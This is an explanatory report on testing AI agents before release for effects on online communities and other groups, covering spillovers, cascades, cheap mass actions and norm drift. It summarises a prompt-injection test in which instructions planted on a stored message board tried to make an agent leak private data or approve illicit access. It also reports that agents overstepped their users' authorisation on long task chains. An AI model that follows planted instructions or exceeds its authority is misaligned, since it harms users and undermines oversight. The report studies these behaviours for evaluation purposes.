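# Testing AI agents before release for their effects on groups and communities

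## What a group-level effect is, and what tests before release measure now

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, for example by posting, replying, booking or messaging, with little human direction at each step. A community that includes both people and agents is a mixed group. A group-level effect is a change that an agent's presence causes in a property of the group. For example, members might begin to expect a different tone from each other, divide into camps, or stop answering newcomers. Developers run many tests on an AI system before release, but most of them measure what the system itself produces or does, and all of them can miss a change in a group.

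Suppose a company wants to release an assistant agent for online forums. On a gardening forum, for example, it would read new threads, answer questions, welcome new members and summarise long arguments. Before release, the company runs a per-response evaluation, which scores each answer or conversation on its own. Graders check several thousand of the agent's replies for toxic language and factual mistakes. They also check that the agent refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. The agent does well on all of these checks, and the company releases it.

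Some months later the forum might look quite different. A retired grower who used to answer every question about tomato blight now finds that the agent posted a correct answer thirty seconds ago, and moves on. Newcomers get their answers and never post again, because no member ever spoke to them. Or questions that used to go unanswered now get a reply, and more newcomers stay. The regulars may also start to write like the agent, more politely and more uniformly than before. No single reply is at fault, and a grader who reads replies one at a time would miss these changes. An evaluator would have to measure the forum itself, including the share of questions that get an answer from a human member, the share of newcomers who post a second time within a month, and the tone of what members write to each other when the agent is not in the thread.

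### Agents already at work among people

The forum agent is hypothetical, but similar products are in use. An appendix added in late September to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's "dots", always-on agents that take on recurring work and follow up by text message, email and Slack. They often hand parts of the work to other agents. If one member of a team runs a dot, colleagues may get its messages even if they don't use one themselves. An effect on people who did not use the agent is called a spillover.

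Coding agents can have spillovers too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers tests of products including Claude Code, an agent that does programming work. When a team shares its code, everyone on the team has to read and work with the agent's changes. A mixed group forms around the shared code, as it does in the Slack channel, though neither looks much like a forum.

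### Treatment, control and the unit of evidence

An agent has changed a forum if the forum would have gone differently without it. Evaluators want to know the total effect, which is the difference between a group in which the agent is fully deployed and the same group without it. Nobody can observe one forum in both states over the same months, so evaluators compare treated forums, which get the agent, with control forums, which don't. They measure the same outcome in both, such as the share of newcomers who post again. A careful evaluator chooses the outcome before seeing any results.

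Randomisation means choosing by chance which forums get the agent. If forums volunteer instead, the ones that sign up may be those whose regulars were already leaving, and the agent will seem to cause a decline that began before it arrived. Random assignment does not depend on whether a forum is declining, so with enough forums, the declining ones will be split about equally between the group that gets the agent and the group that does not.

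Many trials randomise each person separately, which is fine for claims about individuals. For a claim about groups, the unit of evidence is the group. The outcome often exists only at the group level, such as a forum's share of unanswered questions or a split between its camps. Members of a forum also share a history, so their behaviour changes together when a moderator quits or a hard frost brings many worried beginners to a gardening forum.

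An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent runs on one of two forums, and each forum gains 1,000 newcomers. On the forum with the agent, 36% post again, compared with 30% on the other. If all 2,000 newcomers were independent, the standard error of that six-point gap (the typical size of an error from chance alone) would be about 2.1 points, and the company would have a clear result. But suppose return rates vary between such forums with a standard deviation of five points, with or without the agent. The difference between two forums then has a standard deviation of about seven points (5 × √2), so a six-point gap would not be unusual. Adding newcomers to each forum would reduce only the 2.1-point error. With twenty forums on each side, the standard error from both sources together would fall below two points.

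Randomly assigning individual members within a single forum would not solve the company's problem either, because members in the control group would still read the agent's posts. This is one reason evaluators sometimes randomly assign whole groups, a design called cluster randomisation.

### Where existing tests look

Tests of AI systems differ in how much of the surroundings they take in. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide them into three layers:

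- **Capability** evaluation examines the system and its parts, such as its outputs, its training data and the filters around it.
- **Human interaction** evaluation examines people as they use the system, including whether it works better for some than for others and whether they come to rely on it too much.
- **Systemic impact** evaluation examines the wider systems that the AI enters, such as a society, an economy or the natural environment.

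Their example is misinformation. An evaluator can count a model's false statements at the capability layer. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and on how clearly the application labels AI content. Damage to public trust also depends on how people share information and on institutions that check facts. The approach comes from safety engineering, where specialists found that checking each component for faults is not enough when people and software interact freely.

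For the gardening forum's agent, the accuracy score belongs to the capability layer, a study of whether members trust its answers too readily belongs to human interaction, and the number of newcomers who stay belongs to systemic impact. A forum fits in the systemic layer because Weidinger and colleagues include small, local systems, such as the provision of care in a clinic. They also include labour markets and the water that data centres use, so even a long list of systemic tests might contain few on groups.

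They concede that systemic impacts are noisy and hard to assess, and that the direct ones may stay unknown until after deployment. Before deployment, they say, evaluators can get initial insights from forecasts and from experience with comparable technologies. Simulations and limited trials are worth the effort only if they can improve on these sources.

In 2023 few evaluators went beyond the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of by 10 October that year, and found that tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Such a list is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, many of them from the same team, then systematically searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' documentation for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024). They labelled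 more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023 and found the same gap. They attributed it partly to habit, since automated benchmarks are the tool AI practitioners know best.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that the field needs different tools. They call a system's immediate outputs first-order effects, and the longer-term consequences of its use second-order effects. Benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks, measure only first-order effects. To find out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work, Schwartz and colleagues would use programme evaluation, the study of whether something achieves its purpose in practice. They also recommend field tests, and they want the people whom a system affects to help decide what evaluators look for. *Reality Check* is a position paper and provides no new count of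 tests.

Their distinction also differs from the one between persons and groups. A user who slowly loses the habit of looking things up has undergone a second-order effect, even if the user's community hasn't changed. An evaluator could follow all of their advice about time and context and still measure only effects on individuals.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the newest large count, though it covers a narrower question. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. Each was scored on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different populations, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Scores ran from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to make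 sense of the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

Part of that gap probably comes from how the team gathered its material. They searched for outside studies subject by subject, so they were unlikely to include a study under a subject it ignored, while a developer's report that ignored the subject scored zero. This method is less likely to explain the trend over time. Reuel and colleagues found that developers, including Meta, Google and Anthropic, had come to report less, and in less detail, from one model release to the next. Reporting on bias and environmental impact fell most clearly. One of the ten people they interviewed from organisations that build models said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

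None of the seven subjects is a group-level effect. Unequal performance comes closest, but it concerns how well a model works for different populations, not how members of a community treat each other. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, because those depend on where and how someone deploys the model. Their survey therefore doesn't establish how many group-level tests exist. A large number of published tests still seems unlikely, because developers who report so little about properties they can measure in-house probably haven't done much measurement on forums run by other people.

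### What the laboratories report in their system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a model and the tests it ran on that model. The cards from autumn 2026 are long and detailed, but they have no test whose outcome is a property of a group in the places where one would expect it. In the contents list for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September, no heading names a group-level outcome. The tests in OpenAI's appendix on dots measure the agent's own conduct or the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November with a newer model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), lists section headings from that model's card, and they follow the same plan as before.

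Other developers organise their testing around similar dangers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) deals with malicious use, loss of control and dual-use capabilities, which include harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has a category for harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as the misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviours systematically in direct interactions between people and AI. On the forum, that would cover a member who talks with the agent, but not obviously the members who only talk with that member. Developers may have run tests that they never published, so readers can conclude from the cards only that outsiders have no such results to examine.

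Several published tests come close to measuring group-level effects. To measure political even-handedness, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing ideological positions, on 150 topics, and had a Claude model judge whether the answers to both sides were of comparable depth and quality. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for its predecessor. Even-handedness is a good property for a forum agent, but this test measures only the model's answers. The forum members who read them might become less divided or more so.

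Anthropic also tests whether a model can run an influence campaign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, explains that the score reflects how effectively the model plans and carries out a simulated covert operation. This test at least involves an audience, but Anthropic classed the result for Fable 5.1 as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and not human. The test also concerns deliberate manipulation, whereas the forum agent is trying to help.

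The closest thing to a forum in OpenAI's tests is a stored copy of a message board with nobody on it. Evaluators planted instructions on the board to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access, and gave a dot a browsing task with no internet connection. The dot followed the instructions in 0% of runs and never engaged with the board. The result is useful evidence that strangers' agents cannot easily hijack a dot, but the test could not measure what a dot might do to the people on a live board.

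Setting and duration change the results even when a test measures only the agent's own behaviour. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged 60% of Fable 5.1's responses appropriate (±14 points) when it ran the model alone, and 94% (±7 points) on its claude.ai website, where the company adds standing instructions to every conversation. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then a run of related ones, then a last task, and checked whether they overstepped what the user had authorised. Evaluators flagged 8.6% of the samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. A company that tested its forum agent for an afternoon would have little idea of how the agent would behave in the third month, and even less of how the forum's members would.

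OpenAI rated the oversteps in that test as moderate at worst. Its definition of "moderate" covers actions with limited consequences to which a reasonable user might not strongly object, such as an edit to a shared document. The only objections that count are the user's, so a test built this way doesn't measure what the other people who share the document think of the edit, or whether they keep contributing.

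Developers can fairly reply that a company that builds a general model often does not know the settings in which others will use it. Reuel and colleagues use a version of this argument to justify their own scope. It holds for a model that thousands of firms may build into thousands of products. It is much weaker for dots, because OpenAI built the agent itself, connected it to email and Slack, and wrote the policy on when it must ask its user for confirmation. It is weaker still for the company with the forum agent, which knows which forums it has in mind and could find out how many of their members answer each other before the agent starts posting.

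## Why acceptable single responses can still change a community

The graders of the gardening forum's agent scored its replies, not what the replies did to anybody. The company could fix that by measuring effects one interaction at a time, for instance by asking each newcomer whether the agent's answer saved the plant. The total of those effects could still be wrong about the forum. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

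1. What happens in a group depends on how its members respond to each other.
2. An agent can change those responses, or the cost of an action, even if everything it does is acceptable.
3. So the agent's effect on the group need not equal the sum of its effects measured one interaction at a time.

The forum's retired grower stops posting because the agent answers questions first, although each of its answers is correct. A survey of newcomers would show that their problems were solved, but not that the grower had stopped visiting, which matters to anyone who has a harder question next year.

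The sum would be correct if each member's behaviour depended only on that member's own contact with the agent. Suppose the agent only sent private watering reminders, and each of the 500 members who received them saved two plants a year. If nobody acted differently because of anyone else's reminders, the forum would save 1,000 plants a year, and a trial on a random sample of members could predict that. But beginners may have learned to recognise wilting from other members' photographs of their seedlings, and there may now be fewer of those photographs. The loss to beginners would then have to be subtracted from the total, and a one-member trial would not detect it. Statisticians call it interference when one member's contact with the agent affects the results for another.

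The argument shows only that the sum can be wrong. The size and direction of the error depend on the group.

### How one agent can tip a crowd

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that a group's behavior can depend heavily on a single member. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, voting, the adoption of new technology and leaving a boring lecture.

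In an example from Granovetter, 100 people in a square have thresholds from 0 to 99, each threshold being the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to act after seeing only one rioter. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, though the two crowds are almost identical.

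Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and let r(t) be the share acting at step t. At the next step, everyone whose threshold has been reached acts, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops at an equilibrium, where F(r) = r. The average threshold does not determine this equilibrium, because a gap in the distribution of thresholds can stop the process early even if most people would join a larger crowd.

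Granovetter's crowds contain only people. Suppose an agent that always acts joins the second crowd, and people count it as a participant. They now see two participants, the agent and the person with threshold 0. Both people with threshold 2 then join, which makes four participants, and the cascade continues until everyone has acted. In the first crowd the same agent makes no difference, because everyone would have acted anyway. A third crowd, with two gaps in its thresholds, shows what can happen with more than one agent.

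| Thresholds of the 100 people | People who act with no agent | With one agent | With two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 … 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 … 99 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0, 3, 3, 3, 4 … 99 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The agent's act is the same in every cell of the table, but the number of people it brings in ranges from 0 to 99. A grader who saw only the act would have to give it the same score each time. In the bottom row, testing either agent alone would show no effect, but the two together bring in 99 people. On a forum, the act might be a curt reply, a complaint about another member or a welcome to a stranger, so the cascade could be good or bad.

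Real people are less predictable than this, which weakens the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes act a little before their threshold is reached or hold back after it, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew thresholds for groups of 100 from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 25. Without the errors, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the errors, the groups reached full participation within about 25 steps, because someone eventually acted early and restarted the stalled cascade. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten steps, while groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before.

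If real groups behave like these simulated ones, a single agent is more likely to change the outcome in a small team's Slack channel than in a forum with thousands of regulars, where someone would probably have started the cascade anyway. However, the forum agent posts in every new thread, so it has a much larger presence than a single regular.

Groups made up only of language models allow a cleaner check on whether tests of individual models predict how a group behaves, because researchers can question each model alone as often as they like. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction among models could magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn the preferences they had alone. These effects did not grow in proportion to the size of the group, so an evaluator who tested one model,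 or a group of one size, could be wrong about a larger group. In a mixed group, people may dampen or redirect such effects, so the result supports the general argument but does not predict what would happen on a forum.

### Agents that follow the crowd sooner than people do

An agent can also affect a cascade without starting it, by joining earlier than a person would. Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, published in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026. They used two experiments in which people had made choices with information about what others were doing, one on supporting energy policies and the other on switching to a new messaging app. They gave the same kinds of choices to five language models and estimated how much support from others each model needed before it adopted an option. The models generally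 needed less support than people did, though GPT-5 was an exception.

Hitz and colleagues then simulated how a behaviour would spread through networks of people and agents. According to a Russian news report, Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), the human data came from 277 people for the energy policies and 284 for the app, and the 155,520 simulations ran on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers. Hitz and colleagues found that when agents based on GPT-3.5 made up 20% of a network, support for energy policies spread 1.14 times as widely as among people alone, and the messaging app spread 2.22 times as widely.

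The same model produced a small change in one setting and more than doubled adoption in the other, so an evaluator could not have predicted the group effect from the model alone. The sizes of the two effects deserve less weight than this difference, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the exception for GPT-5 suggests that newer models may behave differently. The study also placed no agents in a real community. The models answered structured questions and the researchers calculated the spread, so it remains open whether people would respond to an agent's choice of messaging app as they do to a friend's.

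### When an action becomes cheap

An agent can change a group even if nobody imitates it. In *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, a talk on how to assess AI's effects on society, Leibo (2024) gives the example of Granary Square in London, where it is hard to get a table for dinner. Someone asks an AI assistant to book at many restaurants, then keeps one booking and cancels the rest. People could always have done this themselves, but few would have spent an evening on the telephone to do it, whereas using the assistant takes almost no effort.

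Suppose 100 parties want dinner, and one of them books five tables and later cancels four. The restaurants receive 104 bookings and would hardly notice the four cancellations. If all 100 parties do the same, the restaurants receive 500 bookings and lose 400. Every call might be courteous, and every cancellation might follow the restaurant's rules. But the restaurants now have to respond, perhaps by charging a cancellation fee or refusing telephone bookings, and even people who have no assistant can no longer get a table the old way.

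Leibo describes this as a change of equilibrium. In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. His example is a two-player game with three equilibria, whose payoffs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Suppose society starts at (2, 2). A new technology might move it to (1, 1), where both players are worse off, which he calls an equilibrium risk. It might also let society reach (3, 3), which he calls an equilibrium opportunity. For the restaurants, the better outcome might be assistants that release unwanted tables days ahead and offer them to people on a waiting list.

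A test that looks only for harm would miss half of the shifts Leibo describes. Leibo expects these shifts to take months or a few years, because each person who changes gives others more reason to change, so a short test could miss all of them. For example, nobody would have seen a cancellation fee in the booking assistant's first week.

Public bodies are in a similar position to the restaurants. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that government offices rely on the effort it takes to comment on a proposed rule, appeal a decision or request records to keep submissions to a number staff can read. An AI system lets one person send thousands of distinct, plausible submissions. Each could comply with the model's usage policy and the agency's rules, but together they could take up all of the staff's time. Many agencies must by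 law accept and process what they receive.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat this as a congestion game, in which many players draw on one limited resource. Each sender gains visibility by submitting more, but if everyone does so, each submission gets less attention. The agency could use AI to sort the submissions, but the sorting system would then determine who gets heard, and its mistakes might harm some people more than others. This kind of overload can happen without AI, which would mainly reduce the number of people needed to cause it. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with records requests, and Maricopa County had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

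Some evidence suggests that AI is already adding to the load. The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints about the EU's administration in 2025, a rise of 54%. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026), the office attributed the rise partly to AI tools that suggested it to people looking for help. A grader would probably mark that suggestion as helpful. The office called the greater public awareness very positive, but said it had to change how it works to keep up. Inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492, so complaints per inquiry went from about five and a half to about seven. That could mean that the office is stretched or that chatbots send it more complaints outside its remit, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

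Governments may respond much as the restaurants would. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that Australia's government has considered bringing back application fees for freedom-of-information requests, after officials pointed to a wave of AI-generated ones. A fee would restore some of the old friction, but people who write their own requests would pay it too. The researchers have found no evidence yet of autonomous agents navigating government portals, so the cases so far involve people who use AI to write or to get advice. Agents that can also file the forms would reduce the effort further.

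### Errors that helped groups solve a problem

The examples so far involve acceptable acts with bad or mixed results, but flawed acts can also have good results. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) found that deliberate mistakes by bots helped groups of people coordinate.

An online experiment recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions of a colouring game. Each session had a network of 20 positions, and each player picked green, orange or purple and could change at any time. The group won when no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone's pay depended on how quickly that happened, with a limit of five minutes. Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours'. Often every player had chosen the best colour given what they could see, but a clash remained that no single change could remove. The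 group could then win only if someone made a move that looked wrong.

In most sessions, three bots replaced three of the human players, and the remaining players did not know that bots were playing. The bots normally chose the colour that reduced clashes with their neighbours, but they chose at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, depending on the session. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether the bots had the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones.

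Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 games (67%), with a median time of 232.4 seconds. When bots that erred 10% of the time held the central positions, groups solved 17 of 20 (85%), and the median fell to 103.1 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of error rate and position made a significant difference. Bots that never erred reduced the number of clashes but made the unsolvable ones last longer. Bots that erred 30% of the time broke up those deadlocks but created new clashes elsewhere. Only bots that erred 10% of the time reduced both clashes and deadlocks. They also reduced deadlocks between people who had no bot as a neighbour, so part of the benefit came from changes in how people played with each other.

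An evaluation of single responses would have marked each random move as a fault, because the move ignored the bot's immediate situation and could create a clash. The bot that made no random moves would have scored best, but it did not significantly help groups. User ratings would also have been misleading, because people were less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved.

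The result rests on only 20 sessions for each type of bot, and the significant comparison (p = 0.015) was one of nine. It would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, although a joint test of all the conditions also found a difference (p = 0.024). A further experiment with 340 people, who knew that bots were playing, gave similar solution times. Christakis (2019), in *How AI Will Rewire Us*, later wrote that groups with mistake-prone bots "consistently outperformed" groups whose bots made no mistakes. That claim is broader than the paper's finding, which held only for one error rate in one kind of position.

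Bots can also help without making errors. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* reports an experiment with 1,024 people in 64 networks, in which bots raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%, mainly by changing who was connected to whom. A test of the bots' own messages or moves would not normally cover those connections.

### What people carry over to the next person

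If a bot can change how people treat each other, that change might continue after the bot is gone. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this in two experiments with 4,171 people in total. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who was a real person.

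Harrell and Traeger told some participants that their first partner was a bot and others that it was a person, but it was always a program. Any difference between the two groups therefore came from the belief and not from what the partner did. They also varied the partner's strategy. It always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the participant's last move.

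People who thought they had played with a bot later cooperated less with the new human partner. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were about half as high (an odds ratio of 0.48), but they were also more likely to doubt that the second partner was real, which could explain some of the drop. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of their experience in the first phase, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. The odds ratio was then 0.74, so someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would do so about 53% of the time. Lower empathy towards the supposed bot accounted for part of the effect.

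The first partner's strategy also affected how people treated the next person. They cooperated more after a tit-for-tat partner than after a random one, and came to cooperate less after a partner who always defected. These effects were about the same size whether people thought the partner was a bot or a human. So a reciprocating bot encouraged cooperation, but it left people less cooperative than the same program did when they thought it was human. A test of the bot's moves could not find that difference, because the moves followed the same rule in both cases.

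These bots were very simple, and participants saw only a picture of a robot. An agent that writes friendly messages might have a weaker or even opposite effect. The experiments also tracked the effect only from the bot to the next partner, not from that partner to anyone else.

Christakis has argued for years that developers and governments should look for such effects. In his 2019 essay, he wrote that it would be reckless to release new forms of AI without first taking social spillovers into account. He compared the problem to brake lights, which the law requires largely to protect people in the cars behind. In *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (2023), he asked governments to evaluate more closely whether AI systems fit human social interests and to provide for more safety testing.

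In a driving experiment that Shirado led, people repeatedly drove towards each other in a game of chicken, and some could let an automatic system decide whether to swerve. Afterwards they were less likely to take turns giving way, and they crashed more often when they drove without the system. Each automatic swerve that avoided a collision was acceptable on its own, but the system seems to have weakened a habit of reciprocity that drivers needed once it was off.

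### Do these effects last and spread?

A sceptic could still doubt that this matters for most communities, because people meet many influences in a day and most of them fade or never get past the first person. Harrell and Traeger's second experiment gives some support for this doubt. The benefit of having been paired with a partner who always cooperated was gone by the third round with the new partner, and the benefit of a partner who played tit for tat was gone by the fifth. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a game in which they could contribute to a common good, on networks that ranged from separate cliques to random connections. Tight cliques should have helped cooperation if it spread and reinforced itself among neighbours, but the shape of the network had no significant effect on average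 contributions.

The evidence on harm is less reassuring. In the same experiment by Harrell and Traeger, cooperation dropped by the fourth round after people were paired with a partner who always defected, and the drop lasted until the end. Christakis also describes a game in which about two-thirds of players were generous at first. A few bots posing as people then kept their money every round, and the human players eventually stopped cooperating altogether. If good influence fades faster than bad, an agent that is usually helpful but occasionally selfish could do more harm than good, though ten rounds of an online game are weak evidence that it does fade faster.

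Suppose each person whose behaviour changes then changes R other people on average. One direct change leads to 1 + R + R² + … changes in total, which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. If R is 0.2, the total is 1.25, and a study of direct effects would miss a fifth of it. If R is 0.8, the total is 5, and the same study would miss four-fifths. If R is 1 or more, the change keeps spreading until no one is left to change or something else stops it. The two sides in effect disagree about the size of R, which the sceptic assumes is small. This calculation treats everyone as equally easy to influence, but people in Granovetter's crowds differ in this respect, so R could also jump as more people join in.

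Two points count against the sceptic even if R is small. First, the bots in the cooperation experiments left after ten rounds, while the forum agent would post every day. Daily posts can still shape a group even if the influence of each one fades within a week. Second, a change in how much effort something takes does not depend on anyone's memory. Bookings and complaints stay easy to make for as long as the assistants are available, and a restaurant that has introduced a cancellation fee may keep it.

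Experiments could settle much of the disagreement for a particular agent. Researchers would have to follow people two and three steps away from the agent, keep it in place for months, and then remove it from some groups to see whether the old behaviour returns. The most direct test is to estimate the agent's effect on members one at a time, add up the results, and compare the sum with the total effect measured on whole groups. If the two agree across many groups, the sceptic is right about that agent, and the company can rely on much cheaper tests of individual members. The company can't rely on those tests if the total effect is far larger than the sum or goes in the opposite direction.

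## Norm drift: how a group's expectations change and how to measure it

Norm drift is a gradual change in a group's norms that no member proposed or decided on. Members' beliefs about what they ought to do sustain these norms, and an agent can change those beliefs even if nobody wants it to. The forum company can easily count how many beginners' questions its members answer, but it is harder to find out whether members still think they ought to answer. That belief may determine how many questions get answered next year.

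### What makes a behaviour a norm

*The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm by what people believe about each other. Take a rule such as "if you know the answer to a beginner's question, give it". The rule is a norm on the forum if enough members meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and which situations it covers.
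2. They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough other members follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough other members think they should follow it too (a normative expectation).

Some people will follow a norm only if they also believe that others might reward or punish them. Bicchieri applies the definition only to situations where the individual's interests partly conflict with the group's. For example, answering beginners' questions on a forum takes up an evening, but a forum where nobody answers is of little use to anyone.

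A norm can exist even when few people follow it, because the preference to follow it is conditional. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt. An observer counting returned favours would have seen very few, even though people felt the duty to return them strongly enough to change when they repaired their houses.

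The forum agent can therefore weaken the norm of answering without discouraging anyone. If it always replies first, the retired grower sees fewer members answering and may conclude that members are no longer expected to answer. The grower might still be willing to answer if those expectations returned. Newcomers who joined after the agent may never learn that the rule existed, so they would have no earlier expectations to restore.

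### Habits, conventions and norms

People can all do the same thing for different reasons. Bicchieri points out that most people brush their teeth in the morning and would continue if everyone else stopped, which makes it a habit. A convention, such as driving on one side of the road, solves a coordination problem. People follow it because others do, and they usually have no reason to deviate. A convention needs only empirical expectations, while a social norm also needs normative ones.

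| | Would members stop if others stopped? | Would they stop if others no longer thought they should do it? | Example on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | No | No | Reading new threads over breakfast |
| Convention | Yes | No | Writing "BER" for blossom end rot |
| Social norm | Yes | Yes | Answering beginners' questions |

The same behaviour can belong in different rows for different groups. In one of Bicchieri's examples, casual clothes on Fridays are just a fashion in an office, but a gang may punish a member who ignores its dress code.

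A behaviour can also move from one row to another. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes a tendency to go from believing that people do something to believing that they ought to do it. Members might start using an abbreviation for convenience and later scold newcomers for not knowing it. Members may also uphold a norm that most of them dislike if each one takes the others' compliance as a sign of approval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. An agent that posts hundreds of times a week could produce it by making a style look more popular than it is.

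### Drift or decision

Unlike laws, social norms usually have no date or author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes the norms most worth studying as those that emerge from people's interactions "without planning or design". An evaluator can use this lack of planning to tell drift from deliberate change. If forum members discuss the agent's tidy answers and vote to require the same layout, the change is deliberate, even though the agent gave them the idea. If the layout spreads for six months before the moderators add it to the rules, the norm had already drifted and the new rule made it official.

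To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to measure expectations at regular intervals and keep a dated record of proposals, polls and moderators' announcements. Drift can also be welcome, as when a rude forum becomes kinder, so detecting it is not by itself enough to decide whether to stop a release.

### A forum that starts to sound like its agent

Suppose that six months after the agent's release, a group's members write much as it does. They thank the person who asked a question, list possible causes under headings and end by offering more help. Has a norm changed?

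Members' writing may have changed without a change in the group's norms. Some members may be pasting questions into their own AI assistants and posting the output. Others may have picked up the agent's phrases by reading them every day, and would now use them even when writing to a relative. Members may use the headings as a convention, because they make threads easier to search, and would stop if everyone else did.

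A style of posting is a norm only if members also believe that other members think posts should be written that way. One sign would be that a retired grower who has always written things like "Blight. Burn the plants." now draws criticism for it or apologises in advance. Comparing the texts could give the same result whether or not members believe this, so the evaluator also has to ask them what they expect of each other.

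### Measuring expectations and behaviour

In 2013 the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a way to measure what a group considers appropriate. To use it, the evaluator shows members the grower's blunt answer and asks them to rate it on a scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. Members earn a bonus if they choose the rating that most other members choose. A member who likes blunt answers but believes the rest of the forum doesn't will earn more by reporting the forum's view. The bonus rewards members for correctly guessing the shared standard and reduces the temptation to give an answer because it sounds nice.

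If most members choose "somewhat appropriate" before release and "somewhat inappropriate" six months later, the standard has probably changed. The instructions must specify whose answers members should try to match, because those who try to match people in general will report ordinary good manners rather than the forum's. The method can't show whether anyone follows the standard.

An evaluator can use a survey to ask about the two kinds of expectation separately. The survey might ask members how many of the last ten beginners' questions were answered by a member, and the evaluator can check their replies against the forum's records. It might also ask how many members out of 100 think that a person who knows the answer should give it. To find out whether the preference is conditional, the evaluator could tell a random half of the members how many people actually answered last month, and see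 whether those who had guessed too low begin to answer more.

Removing the agent can help show why members' behaviour changed. If they go back to their old behaviour within days, they were probably reacting to the agent's presence. If the new behaviour continues, their expectations may have changed, as when people carry cooperation or selfishness over from a bot to their next human partner. The new behaviour may also be a habit, so the evaluator should repeat the survey after removing the agent.

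The easiest measure is the similarity of language over time. A language model turns each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the posts have little in common. An evaluator could track how similar members' posts are to each other, which measures uniformity, and how similar they are to the posts the agent wrote in its first month, which measures whether members are moving toward the agent's style. Control forums are essential because people everywhere may be picking up the style of chatbots.

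### Mixed groups that had to agree on a description

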